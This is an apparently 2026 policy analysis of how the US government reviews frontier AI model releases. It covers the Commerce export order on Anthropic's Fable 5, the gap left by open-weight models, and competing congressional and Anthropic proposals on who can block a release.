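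The White House denies that companies need its permission to release models. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the part of Trump's June order that disclaims mandatory licensing, and said tests and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

This accurately describes the law, since no statute or published rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. But it doesn't describe what happened with GPT-5.6 very well. Smillie reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, and Lutnick reportedly wanted the relevant agencies to have "approved" the model. OpenAI also waited for an answer, which is hard to explain if it did not need permission.

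Conner's case has weaknesses too. He wrote that Axios' report of a green light had formalised government approval, but an anonymous source's phrase could not do that. He also relies largely on two companies' models in one summer, before the framework existed. Altman expected the next review to be much smoother, and said he supported testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

A developer with no foreign customers and confidence in its legal position could probably refuse the government and still release its model, because Commerce could not use an export order to stop its American sales. Refusing would be riskier for OpenAI, which has customers all over the world. For companies like OpenAI, the system in June and July worked much like licensing, although the government had to enforce it with an export power of doubtful scope.

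Licensing by law would have some advantages for these companies. They would know which models needed a licence, what evidence to submit and how to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the existing approach as a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

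### Models whose weights are already public

The June order worked because Anthropic kept Fable 5 on computers it controlled. If the company had published the model's weights, it could not have deleted other people's copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) made the same point but argued that export controls could still work at the right chokepoints.

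One such point might be just before publication, when an American developer still controls every copy of its weights. A letter from BIS could in principle restrict their export. The developer could object that the EAR doesn't cover published items, and if BIS made an exception to that rule for dangerous models, it would probably face a free-speech lawsuit.

Once a model is published, the government has to restrict someone other than the developer. Large models need powerful chips to run, so BIS can limit who buys those chips. Cloud companies could also refuse customers they know to be hackers. These measures would make a published model harder to use on a large scale, but they would not stop someone who already had enough computers.

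A letter to Anthropic also does not stop a hacker from using a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 instead, and Chinese developers have little reason to join a voluntary American review.

The August framework leaves out open models, even though an early review would matter more for them because nobody can withdraw them after release. If the NSA misses a danger in a closed model, the company can withdraw the model the next day. The best argument for leaving out open models is that the strongest models are closed and a review would slow down American open developers while their Chinese competitors carried on, but this argument gets weaker as open models improve.

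Nvidia, which favours open models, took part in the August meetings, and Huang had met Lutnick and Trump the week before. But there is no public evidence that he persuaded them to leave open models out.

### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals would give Congress a larger role, but they differ on who could stop a release. None had become law by early December.

The draft *Great American AI Act* would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and put it into practice before deploying a new model, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who had questioned Lutnick in June, circulated the draft for comment in the summer. Outsiders could check a company's behaviour against a published plan, which they cannot do with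 the secret framework. But a revenue threshold could miss a small company with a very capable model.

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would give a judge the final decision on whether to block a model. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

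Under that standard, officials would have had trouble blocking Fable 5 in June. They would have had to show a judge why Amazon's finding was so dangerous, and the evidence they made public did not come close to proving an imminent catastrophe. The standard would have protected Anthropic and its customers from a hasty decision. But it could also protect a dangerous model, because officials may not be able to prove that a disaster is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders difficult to obtain.

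Conner suggested a compromise in which Congress would let the president temporarily restrict a model. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

| Approach | Who decides | On what evidence | Review by courts |
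|---|---|---|---|
| The June order | Commerce Secretary | Whatever the government considers sufficient, which it need not publish | Very limited |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the government can block a model |
| Conner's proposal | The president, temporarily | Risks that Congress would have to define | After the president acts |

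Conner's approach suits an emergency like the one officials believed they faced on June 12, because they could act within hours and defend the decision afterwards. Its success would depend on how quickly a court heard the case and how long a "temporary" order lasted. Lutnick withdrew his order after 18 days, so a hearing a month after it was issued would have come too late to help a company.
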